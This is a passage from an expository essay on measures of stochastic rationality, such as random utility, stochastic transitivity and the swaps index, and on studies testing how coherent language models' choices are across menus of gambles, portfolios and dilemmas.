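For more budgets, Kitamura and Stoye cut each budget line into segments at the points where other lines cross it. All bundles on a segment give the same revealed-preference comparisons, so only the probability of choosing from each segment matters. They list every pattern of segments, one per budget, that a single utility function could produce. The probabilities are consistent with random utility exactly when they are a weighted average of these patterns.

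The list can be very long. With 25 budgets and two goods, each budget line can have 25 segments, so there can be up to 25²⁵ (about 10³⁵) patterns to sort through. There are shortcuts for two goods. Kitamura and Stoye applied their test to British household spending on up to five goods. The estimated probabilities violated the condition, but by no more than sampling error could explain.

### The slip policy fails and the mixture policy passes

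At the first prices, the slip policy errs 5% of the time, and the bundle it then buys would have cost less than its income at the second prices. At the second prices, it always buys one bundle, which would have cost less than its income at the first prices. So p + q = 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, and the policy fails.

The mixture policy tosses a coin to choose between two tastes. From each budget, it has a 50% chance of choosing a bundle inside the other budget, so p + q = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, and it passes. It must pass because it is a random utility model by construction. The average Afriat index ranks the two policies in the opposite order, with 0.99 for the slip policy and 0.95 for the mixture policy.

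The slip policy could pass by making more mistakes. Suppose it also had a 5% chance of slipping at the second prices, where it would buy (0.5, 1). That bundle is outside the first budget, so q would fall to 0.95 and the sum to 1. We could then describe the slips as choices the system makes when it follows a second utility function, which it does 5% of the time.

Sampling error matters here too. We can rewrite the condition as p ≤ 1 − q, where p is how often the system chooses inside the other budget at the first prices and 1 − q is how often it chooses outside the other budget at the second. Suppose that, in 100 draws at each set of prices, five choices at the first prices fall inside the other budget and none at the second fall outside. Fisher's exact test then gives a one-sided p-value of 0.03. With 20 draws at each set of prices and one choice inside instead of five, the p-value is 0.5.

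The random utility standard also does not measure how much money a policy wastes. The slip policy fails although it wastes only 1.75% of its spending. Suppose that the mixture policy shops for an owner who always has the first of its two tastes. In half of its choices, it acts on the other taste and buys a bundle when the owner could get one at least as good for 17% of the price. Each of these choices wastes 83% of the budget, so the policy wastes about 41% of the owner's money overall and still passes.

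### Why one menu can't reveal incoherence

A language model that answers with a single token always fits a random utility model within one menu. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling by the softmax rule is the same as giving each option i the score

Uᵢ = zᵢ + τεᵢ

and picking the highest. Here zᵢ is the option's logit, τ is the temperature, and the εᵢ are independent random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve with a longer right tail. Any set of positive probabilities has logits that produce it, so no pattern of answers to one menu could count as incoherent. Contradictions can appear only between menus.

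Buchanan and Foster therefore compared choices across many menus of investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They tested twelve models without extended reasoning at a temperature of 1, and scored them from 0 to 1 on six properties:

- Completeness is the probability that the model answers with one of the offered labels.
- Reflexivity is how evenly it splits its choices when both labels describe the same portfolio.
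- Monotonicity is how often it favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk.
- Transitivity is how often it favours a over c after favouring a over b and b over c.
- Continuity is whether its preference passes through indifference as one portfolio gradually changes from worse to better than another.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives is how little the odds between two portfolios change when a third, worse than both, joins the menu.

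Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The other scores varied:

| Model | Completeness | Reflexivity | Transitivity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 1.000 | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 1.000 | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.996 | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 |
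| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.902 | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.758 | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.970 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.964 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 |
| GPT-4o | 0.998 | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 |

A reflexivity score near 0 means that the model nearly always picks the same label when the two portfolios are identical. Buchanan and Foster point out that the buyer loses nothing in this case, since the portfolios are the same. But a preference for a label can also decide the choice between portfolios that are nearly equally good. The high transitivity scores don't reflect this, because the researchers showed every menu in both orders and averaged out the effect of position. Someone who asks the model only once gets an answer that position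 can still affect.

The low independence scores are more serious. On a single comparison, a score of 0.5 means the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of 3, and a score of 0.122 means a factor of about 15. Random utility in general allows a new option to change these odds, for instance by drawing choices mainly from a similar option, but here the new portfolio is worse than both others. If every utility function in the mixture favours higher returns and lower risk, none would pick it, so adding it shouldn't affect the odds.

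Fine-tuning can reduce some of these failures. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8B) to follow a chosen utility function and to ignore labels and irrelevant options. Its reflexivity rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 for both utility functions they tried, but its independence score rose to 0.948 for one and fell to 0.800 for the other.

### Majority cycles

Many economists regard random utility as the natural extension of rational choice to probabilities. Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, think this standard is too lenient when the chooser is a single individual. They imagine a politician who tosses a coin before stating any opinion to decide whether to speak as a firm Republican or a committed socialist. Few people would call this politician rational, but the behaviour fits a random utility model perfectly.

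With three options, random utility even allows preferences that form a cycle. Suppose a system draws one of three rankings with equal probability: A over B over C, B over C over A, or C over A over B. Two of the three rankings put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A. The system therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 2/3. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with rankings in place of voters.

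Random utility does limit how strong such a cycle can be. Any ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps, so the three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The system above reaches this limit. If each step had a probability of 0.7, the sum would be 2.1 and no random utility model could explain the choices.

Stochastic transitivity rules out these cycles. Suppose the system chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. The weak version requires it to choose x over z at least half the time. The moderate version requires the probability of choosing x over z to be at least as high as the lower of the other two probabilities, and the strong version requires it to be at least as high as the higher.

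Ok and Tserenjigmid reanalysed two experiments in which 26 people chose 20 times between each pair of five gambles. The choice frequencies of 16 people were consistent with random utility, but four of these 16 violated weak stochastic transitivity. These counts do not account for sampling error.

Strong stochastic transitivity, by contrast, is too strict. Ok and Tserenjigmid borrow an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, in which someone can't decide between trips to Paris and Rome and would toss a coin. If the Paris trip were a dollar cheaper, she would certainly prefer it to the same trip at full price, but she might still toss a coin between the cheaper Paris trip and Rome. This seems reasonable, yet the condition requires her to choose the cheaper Paris trip over Rome every time.

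### Ignoring the unlikely answers

Ok and Tserenjigmid's own measure turns probabilities back into definite choices by ignoring unlikely answers. No cut-off is obviously right, so they use all of them:

1. In each menu, divide the probability of each option by that of the most likely option.
2. Pick a threshold λ between 0 and 1, and keep only the options whose ratio is at least λ.
3. Check whether some transitive ranking explains the kept options in every menu, meaning that they are exactly the options that nothing else in the menu beats. The ranking may leave some pairs unranked.
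4. Repeat for every λ. The index is 1 minus the total length of the range of λ for which no such ranking exists.

One system is at least as rational as another if it passes at every threshold where the other passes. This ordering can't compare every pair of systems, but the index can.

In the example with three equally likely rankings, the less popular option in each pair is chosen half as often as the other, a ratio of (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. If the threshold λ is at most 1/2, we keep both options in every pair and there is no contradiction. If λ is higher, we keep only the more popular option in each pair, and the resulting preferences form a cycle. The system fails at all thresholds between 1/2 and 1, so its index is 1/2.

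Unlike the Afriat index, this measure distinguishes Alice from Bob. They switch between the same two tastes, Alice one time in ten and Bob every second time. Suppose the switches are random and both choose among bundles that include (1, 9), (3, 3) and (9, 1). The two tastes rank these in opposite orders, with (3, 3) in the middle. Bob picks (3, 3) half the time when it is paired with either of the others, but never when all three are available. No threshold makes these choices consistent, so his index is 0. Alice's choices are inconsistent only at thresholds up to 0.1/0.9, so her index is 8/9, or 0.89. The mixture policy behaves like Bob, so its index is also 0, although it passes the random utility test.

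The index behaves oddly when errors are frequent. Suppose that a system picks its favourite option except for a probability t of a "tremble", in which case it picks any option in the menu with equal probability. With k options in total, its index is

1 − [t/(2 − t)] × [(k − 2)(1 − t)/(k − (k − 1)t)].

For 11 options, this gives:

| Probability of a tremble | Index |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 5% | 0.979 |
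| 20% | 0.911 |
| 50% | 0.750 |
| 82% | 0.598 |
| 95% | 0.729 |
| 99% | 0.920 |
| 100% | 1 |

A system that trembles 99% of the time scores higher than one that trembles 20% of the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid defend this result by arguing that we can't call something a mistake if it happens nearly every time. A system that picks everything with equal probability may be indifferent, and indifference isn't irrational. This defense seems less convincing if the system also ignores obvious improvements, so a tester should include some menus in which one bundle contains more of everything.

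If every menu has only two options, trembles don't lower this index, because the favourite of each pair stays the same. The index is also too coarse for systems that always give the same answer, because they score either 0 or 1, and a single small contradiction is enough for a 0. In an experiment in which 144 people faced 79 pairs, 122 of them scored 0, mostly people who rarely randomised. The Afriat index handles these cases better because it measures the size of the contradiction.

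### The swaps index

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index, from 2015, treats randomness as error. For choice probabilities, it looks for the ranking that best fits the choices and counts the better options that the system passed over:

swaps index = the minimum, over all rankings, of Σ P(x, S) × (number of options in S ranked above x).

P(x, S) is the probability of choosing x from menu S, and the sum runs over every menu and every option in it. Lower values are better, and the value is 0 only if the system always follows one ranking.

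The table applies the different standards to six systems that choose between two of the options A, B and C at a time. The middle column gives the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

| System | Probabilities | Random utility | Weak stochastic transitivity | Ok and Tserenjigmid's index | Swaps index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking, no errors | 1, 1, 0 | passes | passes | 1 | 0 |
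| One ranking, 10% errors | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | passes | passes | 1 | 0.3 |
| A fair coin for each pair | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | passes | passes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Three equally likely rankings | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 | passes | fails | 0.5 | 1.33 |
| A stronger cycle | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | fails | fails | 0.43 | 1.3 |
| A cycle every time | 1, 1, 1 | fails | fails | 0 | 1 |

The fair coin has the worst possible swaps index and the best possible score on Ok and Tserenjigmid's measure. In the last four rows, the swaps index improves as the cycle gets stronger, because even a perfect cycle agrees with some ranking on two pairs out of three, while a coin agrees with any ranking only half the time. Ok and Tserenjigmid object that the swaps index leaves no room for indifference and largely ignores transitivity. Someone who wants to predict a system's choices may still prefer the swaps index, because the perfect cycle is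 more predictable than the coin.

### Transitivity in Llama models

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) tested ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on five sets of gambles from experiments with people. A typical question offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00 or an 8/24 chance of $4.75. The researchers wrote each question in six formats and asked it with the gambles in both orders and with ten random seeds, for a total of 60,000 answers.

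They compared the answers with weak stochastic transitivity and with random utility, which they call the mixture model of transitive preference. For each of the 300 combinations of language model, gambles and format, they calculated how much better or worse each standard explained the answers than a model that allows any choice probabilities. Of the 600 comparisons, only 11 gave substantial evidence against a standard, ten against random utility and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from language models fine-tuned for chat or instructions, and seven came from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct model. Six came from the format with percentages and dollar signs.

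With five options, only 12% of all possible sets of choice probabilities satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and 5% satisfy random utility, so passing isn't automatic. But the researchers combined the answers from both presentation orders before testing. A model that always picked the gamble listed first would therefore seem to choose each gamble half the time, and would pass both tests without preferring any gamble. Buchanan and Foster found strong position effects in most of their models, so some of the Llama models may have passed this way. Reporting results for each order separately would show whether they did.

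### Fitting one utility scale to many choices

Mazeika and colleagues took a different approach in 2025. They fitted a utility scale to a language model's choices between pairs of outcomes and treated a good fit as a sign of coherence. Their model, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, gives each outcome a normally distributed utility with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is then

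Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They found that the fit improved as models grew larger. Andrews cites the work as evidence that larger models largely satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but sometimes have unappealing goals.

*How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to 144 scenarios about education. It asked about all 10,296 pairs ten times each at a temperature of 1, and measured fit by how often the fitted scale predicted the more frequent choice. This measure ignores the strength of each preference, since a pair split six to four counts as much as a unanimous one. It can also be high when the choices contain cycles. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), all 28 fitted scales predicted more than 85% of held-out choices, but an accuracy of 85% still leaves about one choice in seven unexplained. The same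 study tested whether models did better work when success would fund an outcome they ranked highly, and reported a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

A good fit may also reflect the prompt as much as the model. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used 6,000 tasks to fit separate scales to one model's choices under six personas and with no persona. Most of the scales were only weakly correlated, and no correlation exceeded 0.51. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) varied the model, the outcome and the way of asking. It found that 87.6% of the variance separating one model from another was specific to particular combinations of all three. A difference between two models in one prompt format therefore poorly predicts their difference in another. The study also cites work from 2025 that found coherent preferences in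 only 10.4% of the model-category combinations it tested, and none at all in 54.2%.

Mazeika and colleagues' method treats all variation as noise around one scale. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this assumption on seven open-weight models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person to sacrifice in a car accident, the larger of two cities and the longer-lived of two isotopes. If each option has one score and independent noise of the same kind, the choices must satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. Nearly all the models violated it by more than sampling error could explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options were fixed. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b favored sacrificing a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored sacrificing the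 old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues use the term "random utility" for models with a single set of scores. Their result therefore doesn't count against random utility in the wider sense, which allows the ranking itself to change. Their own explanation is a version of this wider kind. They assume that the model first draws one of several rankings and then chooses according to it, with some noise. This mixture often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did. In the accident dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 (31B) to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 (14B), compared with 2.57 for people.

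These rankings may not be values. Explaining OLMo 3 (7B)'s answers about which city was larger, a question with a correct answer, took 4.86 rankings. Different prompts or samples may have led the model to rely on different cues, such as how famous a city is. The researchers mention other possible causes of intransitive choices, including comparisons involving several attributes and noise correlated between options.

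### Sensitivity to expected utility

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) measures how closely choices follow subjective expected utility. In its model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(αη), where η is the option's expected utility and α is the sensitivity. Choices are completely random at α = 0 and approach perfect maximisation as α grows.

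Helzner estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at several temperatures. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns whose contents were partly unknown. The results supported a systematic effect of temperature on α in only two of the four combinations of model and task, although a higher temperature might be expected to lower α every time. An answer that depends on many tokens needn't respond to temperature the way a single-token choice does.

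The estimate of α also depends on the assumed theory. A decision maker who dislikes unknown probabilities could choose consistently between the urns and still get a low α, because the theory doesn't allow for that dislike. Helzner therefore limits the conclusions to comparisons within the same design and doesn't rank the two models.

### Error, indifference or changing preferences

The standards differ because they assume different reasons for random answers. The swaps index and Helzner's α suit a system that has one set of preferences but makes errors. Ok and Tserenjigmid's index also allows for a system that has no preference between some options and picks one arbitrarily. Random utility suits a system whose preferences change from one choice to the next. Choice frequencies alone often can't separate these explanations, since any of them could explain why a system picks each of two bundles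 half the time.

A small improvement to one option helps to separate these explanations for random choice. If a system is indifferent between two bundles, adding 1% to every quantity in one of them should make it choose that bundle every time. The mixture policy would still choose each bundle about half the time, because each of its tastes strongly favours a different one. Tversky's traveller, who is unable to compare Paris and Rome rather than indifferent between them, would also still choose each about half the time. If the randomness comes from errors, the probability of choosing the improved bundle should rise only slightly at first, and then further as the improvement grows.

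Buchanan and Foster's results fit that last pattern. After correcting for position, they found that a simple function of return and risk explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the logit gaps between portfolios for the seven open-weight models. The probabilities changed gradually with the attributes, as they would if the model added noise to a stable score. Chawla and colleagues' results on accident dilemmas fit changing preferences better, at least for some models. A single model could well do both, with stable scores for familiar financial questions and several competing rankings for moral ones.

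We could also look for changing preferences by checking whether answers agree more within a conversation than between conversations, but a model that copies its earlier answers would show the same pattern. A tester could avoid this problem by letting the model write its reasoning once and then asking each question separately as a continuation of that text. If the answers agree only when they share the same reasoning, the reasoning probably determines which preferences the model acts on.

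How much it matters that preferences change depends on the use. Someone who uses a language model to simulate a survey wants answers that vary as people's do, so random utility is a sensible standard. An agent that shops for one person should act on that person's preferences every time, and the mixture policy would serve that person far worse than the slip policy.
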